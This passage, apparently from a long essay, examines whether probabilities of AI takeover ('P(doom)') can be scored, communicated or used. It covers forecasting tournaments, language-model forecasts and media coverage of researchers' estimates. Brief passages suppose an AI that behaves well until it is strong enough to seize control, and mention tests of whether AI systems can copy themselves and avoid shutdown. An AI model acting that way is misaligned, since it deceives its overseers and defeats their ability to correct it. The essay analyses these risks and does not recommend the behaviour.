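| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.3 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.3 |

Under the Brier rule, a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not a takeover happens. A forecaster who studied the evidence and found it balanced would therefore get the same score as one who said 50% because she had no idea.

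### What one outcome would show

Suppose Nora gives a 10% chance of takeover by 2100 and Sam gives 50%. If no takeover happens by then, that outcome favours Nora by 90 to 50, or 1.8 to 1, because she gave it a 90% chance and Sam gave it 50%. A listener who had trusted them equally would then put about 64% on Nora being the better guide. A takeover would be stronger evidence, favouring Sam by 50 to 10, or 5 to 1, but perhaps nobody would be able to record or use it.

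More cases would quickly strengthen the evidence. If we could watch ten civilisations like ours and one lost control to AI, the result would favour Nora's probability over Sam's by 1.8⁹ / 5, or about 40 to 1. But we have only one civilisation, and we would have to wait until 2100 to get even the 1.8 to 1 that no takeover would give. If Nora and Sam both assume the yearly risk is constant from 2026, ten years without a takeover would favour Nora's probability by only 1.08 to 1.

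The missing scores also remove the incentive to be honest. If people score a forecast of extinction only when they survive, a forecast of f can only get a Brier score of f². The best strategy is then to say 0%, and a ranking of forecasters would always put whoever gave the lowest probability first.

Tetlock and colleagues similarly point out that nobody can know whether the yearly risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5%, in which case humanity was lucky, or a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the chance of getting through 25 years without a nuclear war is 28%, so the luck needn't have been extraordinary.

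### Telling 1% from one in a million

Someone's record on ordinary questions may reveal almost nothing about how they estimate very unlikely events. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. In both sets, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Both forecasters know the true probabilities. F always reports them, but G never goes below 1%, even when the chance is one in a million. F is therefore the better forecaster, but to be 95% sure that F would have the better average score, we would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier rule.

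The numbers are so large because G's mistake is rare and lowers his score very little. His floor, ε, is 0.01 here. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which make up a fraction ε of the total. On those events, F's expected advantage is of the order of ε under the logarithmic rule and ε² under the Brier rule, which squares small errors. Averaged over all events, the advantage is about ε² (0.0001) under the logarithmic rule and ε³ (0.000001) under the Brier rule. Luck affects the scores much more than this. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the typical error in an average of N scores is √(0.1/N). This becomes smaller than F's advantage only when N reaches roughly 1/ε⁴ (a hundred million) under the logarithmic rule or 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) under the Brier rule.

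Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates such risks. Their conclusion is too strong, because most of the luck in their example comes from F and G answering different questions. If F and G answered the same questions, most of that luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. An examiner could also look only at the 1,000 or so questions with true probabilities below 1%. G's answers would imply that about ten of those events will happen, but only about five would.

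A forecaster's good record on elections and inflation can't settle whether their 1% for AI takeover should have been one in a million, because nobody has a list of a thousand events that are that unlikely, have known outcomes and resemble takeover.

It matters much less for "about a half". If someone habitually gave 50% to events that happen 1% of the time, her record would soon show the error. If she were calibrated, the chance that ten independent events she put at 50% would all fail to happen is 1 in 1,024. Her record can therefore show that she doesn't exaggerate in general, but it can't rule out that she exaggerates about takeover, which is unlike an election whatever probability she gives it.

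Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, so they think it is rational for a forecaster with a range of estimates to report one near the top. They give a better account in a footnote, where they say she should report the mean of her range. Suppose she is 90% sure that the chance of takeover is one in a million and 10% sure that it is 10%. Her mean is 1%, which is ten thousand times the figure she thinks most likely. The rules of probability make 1% her credence, even if it looks inflated, for the same reason that the ordinary average suited Froolow's simulation.

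### Forecasts that have had time to come true

Few people have made long-range forecasts that can be scored. Open Philanthropy found that many historical forecasts were too imprecise to score, and that even a precise one can become impossible to check if, for example, a government agency stops measuring the quantity it predicted.

Tetlock and colleagues had a small set of forecasts that they could score. In 1988 and 1997 they asked specialists and well-educated generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about changes to national borders. The last outcomes became known in 2022.

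On nuclear weapons, the specialists did better than the generalists, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057. They also beat a formula that gave every country the actual frequency of such changes, which no one could have known in advance. When specialists gave a probability above 50%, the event failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists, so they weren't just giving high probabilities more often. Expertise didn't help on borders, where the specialists scored 0.097 and the generalists 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance. Accuracy fell with time on both subjects, about two and a half times as fast on borders.

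So people can have some skill at forecasting 25 years ahead, at least on a subject where change is slow and the causes are fairly well understood. The study had only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. They answered in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they chose questions forecasters had a reasonable chance of answering well, and that the period turned out to be calm. AI development over the next 25 years is unlikely to be as calm or as easy to forecast.

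Their questions about nuclear war come closer to takeover, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In 1997 the specialists in nuclear proliferation gave a 5% chance that somebody would do so within ten years and 11% within 25. The others gave 13% and 18%. No one did, so the specialists have the better average Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. A single use in war by 2007 would have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists 0.85 and the others 0.73. For the century to 2097 the groups gave almost the same probability, 40% and 42%, so even a listener who trusted the specialists' record would have learned nothing from it about the longer period.

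The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament offers a more recent test. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on them. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems achieved. The benchmarks in the table test competition mathematics (MATH), academic knowledge (MMLU) and understanding of long texts (QuALITY).

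| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The olympiad result alone favours the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, or nearly 4 to 1. All four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so together they favour the experts by much less than the roughly 65 to 1 they would if they were independent.

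The superforecasters did better on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts expected $3.50, and it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the experts expected 0.60 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Members of the public did far worse, but the typical expert and the typical superforecaster both failed to beat a simple formula that assumed nothing would change.

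The institute had hoped that near-term accuracy would show whose views on extinction to trust, but it found no correlation between the two. People who scored well on the 38 questions were about as worried about each long-term risk as people who scored badly. Judging extinction may require a different skill, or 38 questions, many of them about unlikely events that didn't happen, may be too poor a measure of skill. Either way, the scores are little help in choosing between the experts' median of 3% for extinction by AI and the superforecasters' 0.38%.

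These results do count against particular reasons for a low figure. A superforecaster who gave 0.38% because she expected slow progress in AI should now give a higher figure, but one who expected people to control even very capable systems has less reason to change hers. More results will come in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

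### Scoring forecasters against each other

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 today, so some researchers compare it with other forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with strong forecasting records into two teams and rewarding each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. The 2022 tournament used this incentive for its long-range questions.

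Karger and colleagues use an example to explain how guessing other people's guesses can bring forecasters closer to the truth. Three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. The danger is that they all say zero, since none of them would then gain by changing their answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and that anyone who does it will arrive at the same number, they can win only by doing it too.

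In a randomised experiment on questions with real answers, people rewarded for predicting each other's forecasts were as accurate as people rewarded under a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than people with no such incentive. Karger and colleagues then had superforecasters use this method to estimate how 13 government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19.

The assumption that people who do the work reach the same number fails for takeover. If Sam has studied AI for years and arrived at 50%, but expects the other team's median to be 1%, he will score best by reporting 1% and hiding his own credence. Karger and colleagues foresaw this problem and answered that forecasters with strong records are known to be well calibrated, so nobody should expect the other team to be biased. That is reasonable for elections and epidemics, but nobody knows whether anyone is well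 calibrated about takeover.

They have a better answer to the worry that forecasters will leave out evidence others may have missed. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a forecaster can safely use it. But the main arguments about takeover are well known, and the two teams can read all of them and still disagree about how good they are.

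Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that the tournament's medians are now public, so anyone who wants to predict the next group of forecasters can start from them. Later tournaments might agree more closely without anybody learning anything about AI. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) allow that the method's gains in information may be modest and may extend only one to five years ahead, but they think it would still be worth using because so many lives are at stake.

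### Looking for early signs

Researchers can also look for events that will or won't happen within a few years and that would change people's minds about takeover. This tests the reasons behind a number. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 forecasting whether North Korea would have nuclear weapons within ten years. One thinks the state has a 20% chance of surviving that long and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it does. The other reverses these figures, so both arrive at 18%. North Korea survived and tested a bomb in 2006, so they get the same bad score, but scoring the steps separately shows that the first was wrong about the state's survival and the second about the weapons.

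Two of Carlsmith's reviewers, Wallace and a software engineer, both put the overall risk at 2%. But Wallace gave a 10% chance that anyone would be able to build the relevant AI systems by 2070, and the software engineer gave 90%. People will be able to score and compare these two forecasts even if there is never a takeover.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried to find the most useful early signs. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their probability that AI causes human extinction (defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining) by 2100. They then wrote 75 precise questions based on the answers. A *conditional tree* arranges such questions in branches, with a probability of extinction at the end of each branch. Eight skilled forecasters estimated how likely the event in each question was and how much it would change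 their probability of extinction.

McCaslin and colleagues measured how informative a question was by how much its answer could be expected to change someone's mind. So a question about an event that would shock everyone scores low if hardly anyone expects the event to happen. They expressed each score as a percentage of the value of knowing for certain whether extinction will occur. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

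A ninefold gain on a very small value is still small. Their best question, about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual, reached 6.34% of the maximum, while the best of the popular questions reached 0.28%. The figures also depend on eight people correctly predicting their own reactions. Carlsmith noticed that people who expected AI to improve were still alarmed when it did, so forecasters may well change their probabilities more than they expect. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this once the first questions resolve.

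In its 2023 project with 22 participants, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for early signs that would bring two opposed groups closer to agreement on the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group began at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. After eight weeks their medians were 20% and 0.12%. The institute asked them to find questions, mostly with answers by 2030, that they expected would change their minds. One of the best questions would close the median pair's gap of 22.7 percentage points by about 1.2 points, or around 5%.

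That question was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If nobody found this by 2030, the worried group would become a little less worried. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said the sceptics would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if there were such a finding, but gave it only about a 1% chance. The possibility of such a finding therefore contributes only about 0.01 of a percentage point to their current estimate.

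The 5% is for a single question. Several together would presumably explain more, but the institute couldn't say how much more because it didn't know how strongly the answers would be correlated. Any one question could also explain only a limited amount. If both groups expected the same event to settle their argument, and agreed about how likely it was, they would already mostly agree.

Two further findings make it doubtful that 2030 will settle the matter. First, the worried participants cared most about evidence of progress in alignment, while the sceptics cared most about evidence of new lethal technologies and of AI systems caught seeking power. Second, the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. If nothing has gone wrong by 2030, that will roughly match what the sceptics predict, but it won't contradict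 someone who expects trouble in 2045.

Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. This is sensible if the peers have found new evidence, but it could also lead to double counting, as when Priya reached 50% based on Maya's one experiment.

### Asking language models

On 11 September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which language models forecast harm from AI. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the dashboard began with GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, and reports the median of their forecasts. All four models come from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they are less varied than their number suggests.

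The models forecast events ranging from limited incidents to the end of human control, over periods from six months to the rest of the century. They estimate the total harm from cyberattacks, human-caused epidemics and AI systems acting against their developers' wishes. Each level of harm can be reached through deaths, illness or economic loss, for example 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. The highest level is a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. AIRO's first forecasts of such a catastrophe caused by AI were 0.01% within a year, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). A few months earlier, the institute's human experts had given 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100 on a similar question.

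Language models can answer thousands of questions and answer them again whenever the news changes, so AIRO should build a long record on smaller harms fairly quickly. It also predicts how capable the best AI will be six months ahead, which people can check. When each model assumed an outcome at the 75th percentile of its own capability forecast, its probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by 42%, an increase that nobody can check directly.

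The institute argues that the models can be trusted because one of them matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's own test of forecasting ability. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more cautious. It includes a series of contests in which professional forecasters scored higher than bots in every quarter from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although one of the four differences could have been chance and those bots are now old. The post also warns against studies that test models on questions whose answers are already known, because a model may have already read the answers. AIRO avoids this problem by forecasting events that haven't happened yet.

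A model that forecasts small harms very well might still forecast large ones badly. A record on small disasters would help if large ones were simply rarer versions of them, but it would have to be extrapolated a long way. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 8,000 times as many people as one that killed 100,000. If AI disasters were as irregular as the terrorist attacks in titotal's example, an estimate extrapolated across that range could change by a factor of about 700,000.

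A takeover may not resemble a small incident. An AI system that wanted control might behave well until it was strong enough to succeed, so a period with few incidents could precede either a safe future or a takeover. Tetlock and colleagues raise the related worry that the human forecasters who do best in ordinary times may be the most surprised by sudden, extreme events. Language models may have the same weakness. PulseAugur's *More capable LLMs make worse forecasts on specific risk-heavy tasks*, a machine-written summary of a new study, reports that more capable models did worse on some problems involving explosive growth or abrupt change.

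AIRO's record on small harms will therefore be more informative if it is bad. If the models assign a 30% probability to incidents that happen 5% of the time, people will have a good reason to distrust their 6% for catastrophe by 2050. If the models are well calibrated on small incidents, that will be weaker evidence for the 6%, because small incidents are easier to forecast than a catastrophe.

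## What do listeners take from the number, and does stating it help?

Few people who hear a forecaster's figure for AI takeover will know her record of predicting small incidents. Most come across the figure in a headline or a conversation and have to decide from a few words how worried to be. Whether the number helps them depends partly on what she would have said instead.

### Words in place of numbers

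In March 1951 American intelligence officials warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording. Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) reports that their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, so they had not agreed on whether an attack was likely.

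Kent and a colleague drew up a table that tied five phrases to percentages, from "almost certainly not" (about 7%) through "chances about even" (about 50%) to "almost certain" (about 93%). They had first tried eleven phrases but decided that their information didn't justify such fine distinctions. Colleagues whom Kent called "poets" resisted the idea. He granted them one good point, that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chooses the phrase. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes a survey that found general agreement about "probable" and much disagreement about other expressions.

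Kent also had a rule that when nobody can estimate an event's chances, the writer should call it "possible", with no adjective, and stop there. He hoped this would prompt readers to make contingency plans, as long as writers didn't dull their attention with too many possibilities. The rule seems to suit Hinton, who told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the risk from AI. But Hinton also thought it foolish to assume a risk as low as 1%, and listeners couldn't have learned that from the word "possible".

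People often misread probability words even when an official table defines them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90% and "very unlikely" for those below 10%. In experiments published in 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people to read sentences from the panel's reports and estimate the probabilities the panel meant. Readers typically gave figures much closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they could look up the definitions. They did better when the sentences included the numbers beside the words, and Budescu and colleagues later found the same pattern across 24 countries. If people treat statements about AI in the same way, a researcher who means 1% by "very unlikely" and one who means 95% by "very likely" will sound closer in their views than they are.

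### How much accuracy the words lose

Clearer statements are useful only if the extra detail contains information. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) answered his question using 888,328 forecasts about world politics from 1,832 volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015.

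Friedman and colleagues rounded each forecast to the middle of a broad category, as if the forecaster had used a phrase instead of a number, and measured how much worse the Brier scores became. Two categories correspond to saying only "we judge that it will" or "we judge that it won't". Three correspond to low, medium and high confidence, and seven to a list of phrases like Kent's.

| Forecasts rounded into | Average loss, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters |
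|---|---|---|
| 2 categories | 31% | 562% |
| 3 categories | 12% | 236% |
| 7 equal categories | 2% | 40% |
| 7 unequal categories in official use | 0.7% | 6% |

The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their scores were so close to zero that a small error was a large percentage. Their median losses were lower, at 142% for two categories and 10% for seven equal ones. The official phrases reduced accuracy very little for forecasters in general, though the best forecasters lost the most. The study is therefore a stronger argument against vague phrases such as "we believe" than against a good vocabulary.

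The losses also depended on how extreme the forecast was. Rounding to seven equal categories turns every forecast from 0 to 14% into about 7%. This makes the expected Brier score nearly 40% worse if an event really has a 1% chance, but rounding 47% to 50% makes it less than 0.5% worse. The data fit this pattern. Superforecasters lost an average of 86% when Friedman and colleagues rounded their most extreme forecasts, and 1.8% when they rounded those near 50%. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which forecasts mass killings, that precision helped especially with very rare events.

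Forecasters in general didn't share that advantage. Rounding their most extreme forecasts slightly improved the score on the typical question, because many people who gave nearly 0% or 100% were too sure of themselves. Putting takeover at 0.1% instead of calling it "remote" therefore adds information if the person is as good as a superforecaster, but otherwise may add only overconfidence. Someone who says "about a half" instead of 47% loses almost nothing.

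The study doesn't show whether anyone has the necessary skill at forecasting takeover. Its forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed, and nobody has shown accuracy about takeover that rounding could reduce. If a researcher's 20% is a poor guess, stating it exactly doesn't make it better. But Kent's reason for using numbers still applies, because it doesn't depend on accuracy. A listener who hears "20%" knows roughly what the researcher believes, while one who hears "a serious possibility" may misjudge it by 60 percentage points.

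### Sounding exact and admitting doubt

Listeners also use the form of an estimate to judge the person who gives it. In 1995 research by Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster, people compared estimates of quantities such as US government spending on education. They tended to prefer a narrow range that just missed the right answer to a wide one that contained it. Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer reported in 2014 that people take a precise number as a sign that the speaker is confident. A stranger could easily misread Christiano's 22% this way, though he included the second digit only to make his sums work.

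The same habit is a problem for anyone who prefers to give a range, as Leike did when he said 10% to 90%. But admitting uncertainty may reduce trust less than speakers fear. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read about figures such as unemployment or migration, with or without some indication that the figure was uncertain. A numerical range lowered their trust only slightly, and by less than a verbal statement that the figure was uncertain.

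Those ranges were fairly narrow and surrounded official statistics, so the result may not carry over to a range that covers most of the probability scale. Listeners' reactions also seem to depend on the cause of the uncertainty. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed the research in the same year and concluded that audiences mostly tolerate error ranges and probabilities but often react badly to disagreement among experts. Any fair account of P(doom) has to include a great deal of disagreement. A speaker who leaves it out may gain trust but will mislead listeners about how settled the question is.

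Professional decision-makers may respond to numbers differently from the general public. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) found that national security professionals who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those who read verbal ones, and more interested in gathering further information. This contradicted critics' long-held fear that precise probabilities would make officials reckless. But when the professionals had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, and the worst estimators were affected most.

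### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

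Audience members chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer moved from "40–60% (roughly a coin flip)" to "60–80% (more likely than not)". Kestin and Soares describe this as a rise from 50% to 70%, which are the midpoints of the two ranges. The mean, which they also calculated from midpoints, rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

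| Had heard about the danger before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing. The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. Kestin and Soares note that people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident, and take this as a sign that the event changed people's beliefs. Successful persuasion would have the same effect whether or not the arguments were good.

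Before the event, people who had heard a great deal about the danger gave estimates similar to those of people who had heard only a little. If an evening of such arguments normally raises a person's estimate by 12 points for good, people who had already heard many of them should have arrived with higher estimates. Perhaps the effect wears off, or people who learn more also meet better counterarguments, or newcomers who choose to spend an evening on human extinction are already unusually worried. Kestin and Soares asked their questions again immediately after the event, so they couldn't see whether the change lasted.

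The survey had no control group that heard a different talk or a sceptic, and people who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree with him, although the survey was anonymous. Soares gave the talk, co-wrote the book and was one of the two people who analysed the answers, and he is president of an organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence. The question also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which probably raised the answers. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems and don't claim the audience was typical. The survey is decent evidence that a sympathetic audience can become more worried in an hour. It can't show how a stated probability affects listeners, because nobody tested the effect of a figure separately from the arguments.

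### Hubinger's post in the news

Most people who heard about Evan Hubinger's estimate in September 2026 got a number and very little argument. His post on X was three sentences long, and Maxwell reproduced it in full. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

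Hubinger's post was slightly ambiguous, because the "it" he put above 10% can mean either that AI *will* kill all humans or that it *could*. Nearly everyone assumed the first, which is surely what he meant, but many headline writers attached the percentage to "could". Taken literally, a 10% chance that AI could kill everyone is a much weaker claim, because AI might be able to kill everyone and never do it.

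Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* fit the lower bound, the ten-year deadline and the speaker's role as a safety researcher at Anthropic into its headline. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* gave the deadline only in the article, which quoted nearly the whole post. Maxwell's own headline changed "more than 10%" to "10%", which turned a lower bound into an estimate.

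Other headlines left out the number. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) also referred to several researchers instead of one, though the article gave Hubinger's name and figure. Eastern Eye's headline, which begins *Why are companies unable to do anything*, describes the companies as "knowing" that AI could kill all humans within a decade. Without the percentage, a reader can't tell whether the companies believe disaster is likely or only that they can't rule it out.

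The number was also attributed to the wrong person. The Canadian newspaper L'Express reported that Jacob Coxon was convinced AI had a 10% chance of killing all humans within ten years. Coxon gave no percentage in the statements that other outlets quoted. He wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", which would be about 2030, but Hubinger's ten years end in 2036. The two remarks appeared within a day of each other. The L.A. Times also seems to have merged them when its summary changed the deadline, since it credited the estimate to "researchers".

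Listeners need to know who gave the figure, because the speaker's position affects how they take it. Coxon had just resigned and was accusing his former employer of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger still worked there, led the research meant to prevent the disaster, and had some reason not to alarm the public about his own company. Some listeners will find a current employee more convincing than a critic who has left, and others will suspect the employee of advertising how powerful the company's products are. A reader who sees 10% attributed to Coxon, then Hubinger, then Hinton could easily think that three people had each worked it out, though Hinton was only judging Hubinger's figure.

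### What speakers use the number for

A speaker can give a sincere figure and still have other reasons for giving it. The *Financial Times* columnist Tim Harford pointed out in September 2026 that people make predictions for small talk, attention and reputation, as well as to help with decisions. He called small-talk predictions "cognitive snack food". His example of predicting for reputation was Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose methods didn't work especially well but who advertised his successes heavily.

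In AI circles the number can also show which group a person belongs to. In the thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, Yudkowsky complained that people use it as "some sort of weird astrological sign". Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, called the term a shibboleth and said that many people had begun to give high figures to signal membership. He recalled a Twitter joke that anyone whose figure was too low would no longer be welcome in the effective altruists' cuddle pile. One reader discussing Yudkowsky's thread disliked a more serious version of this, in which people with high figures recommend ignoring people with low ones, and vice versa. Someone who believes the figure is 2% has a reason to say 20% if her friends all say 50% and would lose respect for her if she gave her real estimate.

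Many speakers want to warn people, as Hinton has said he does. His warning works partly because a listener who can't follow the technical arguments may reasonably be impressed that a Nobel laureate is this worried about his own field. But a speaker who gives a figure without reasons is asking listeners to rely on her authority, and nobody has demonstrated authority on this subject.

Stating a number can also protect the speaker. Harford retells a story about a court astrologer who had correctly predicted a lady's death. King Louis XI of France planned to have him executed, and asked the astrologer to predict his own death. The astrologer answered that he would die three days before the king, which gave the king a reason to keep him alive. A modern forecaster who gives a 10% chance of disaster can claim to have warned everybody if it comes, and to have thought it unlikely if it doesn't. A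 company head who names a frightening figure may also seem so candid that people forget to ask why he is still building the technology.

The L.A. Times reports a cynical theory that leading AI companies emphasise the danger to attract regulation that would hold back new competitors. Coxon insisted that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". He said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press and are more frightened in private. If he is right, some speakers state a lower probability than they believe, whereas the cynics think the public alarm is exaggerated. A listener can't tell from the number alone which account to believe.

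### Whether to say it in public

Harford asks whether the "ritual exchange" of P(doom) figures is a way to start serious conversations about AI or a way to avoid them. He compares the figures to a mainframe manufacturer's careful forecasts of world demand for computing power. The forecasts might have been exactly right, but the company needed to know whether people would compute on mainframes or on laptops and games consoles. Similarly, someone could have an accurate probability of takeover but no idea what a takeover would look like or how to prevent it. Harford also worries that attention to AI comes at the expense of attention to nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers.

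King objects that stating the numbers doesn't persuade people. Most people find both explicit probabilities and the idea of AI killing everyone strange, so when they hear the two together they reject both. Campaigners convinced the world of the dangers of climate change, nuclear war and asteroids while mostly keeping such estimates for academic discussions. King would first get people used to numbers in harmless settings, for instance by saying "60% I'll go to the party tonight". He labelled all this as speculation, and it would be easy enough to test with two versions of a leaflet.

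A reader replied that people could answer King's preferred wording, "It's risky", by saying that all technologies are risky and we are still alive, and couldn't see how to respond to that without probabilities. King still thought it better to let the other side bring up probabilities. But the reader seems right that somebody has to, since the case for treating AI differently from earlier technologies is largely that the chance of a permanent disaster is higher.

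A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* had another worry, that a single figure makes people fatalistic. The figure isn't conditional on what anyone does about the risk, so it sounds as fixed as a constant of physics. Speakers could avoid this by giving separate figures for different courses of action, as Yudkowsky asked, which would show listeners that they can do something.

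The main argument for asking people for their number is that it saves time. *In partial defence of p(doom)*, a LessWrong post whose writer gives a figure of about 80%, uses the example of talking to someone who builds AI at a leading company. If she says 80%, they already agree about the danger and can discuss what people in her position should do. If she says less than 1%, he concludes that she probably doesn't know the arguments, and may explain them. In both cases the useful next question is "why?", and he doesn't think the exact figure matters. He accepts that people mean different things by "p(doom)" and copy each other's answers, and he doesn't recommend spreading the term to those who haven't heard it.

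A low figure doesn't reliably show that someone hasn't heard the arguments. David Thorstad reviewed Carlsmith's report in detail and still gave 0.00002%, and many superforecasters gave figures below 1% after months of discussion. A listener who assumes such people are unfamiliar with the arguments will explain things they already know and miss the reasons they disagree. Asking "why?" before explaining anything would usually prevent this mistake.

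Liron Shapira, who hosts the online show *Doom Debates* and asks his guests for their P(doom), defends the question on narrower grounds. He agrees that if everyone's figure were between 10% and 90%, arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of time. But more than a third of his guests don't accept that range. Some dispute the whole idea of such a probability, and others give a figure like 0.1%. Shapira says the answer may provide only about one bit of information, the amount learned from a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, but he considers it a very useful bit. (If exactly a third of guests fall outside the range, it is 0.92 bits.) When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy analyst Dean Ball, Tegmark gave more than 90% and Ball less than 0.1%, and Shapira thought this explained most of their disagreement about policy.

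Stating a number may help, although a person who already dislikes regulation also has a motive to give a low one. Shapira's argument works best against people who call the term hopelessly vague. Christiano's figures ran from 11% to 46% depending on which disaster he was asked about, and the odds at 46% are about seven times the odds at 11%. The odds at 70% are only about five times those at 30%, so two people who give those figures may just have different disasters in mind. The odds at 50% are 999 times those at 0.1%. A different choice of disaster is unlikely to explain a gap that large, though a different deadline could explain a good part of it. In the Automated AI Risk Outlook's first forecasts, the odds of a catastrophe by 2100 were about 30 times the odds of one by 2030. An interviewer who names the event and the date can therefore learn from "about a half" that the guest's estimate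 is far above 0.1%, but shouldn't read much into the difference between that guest and one who says 30%.

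## Should such numbers inform policy?

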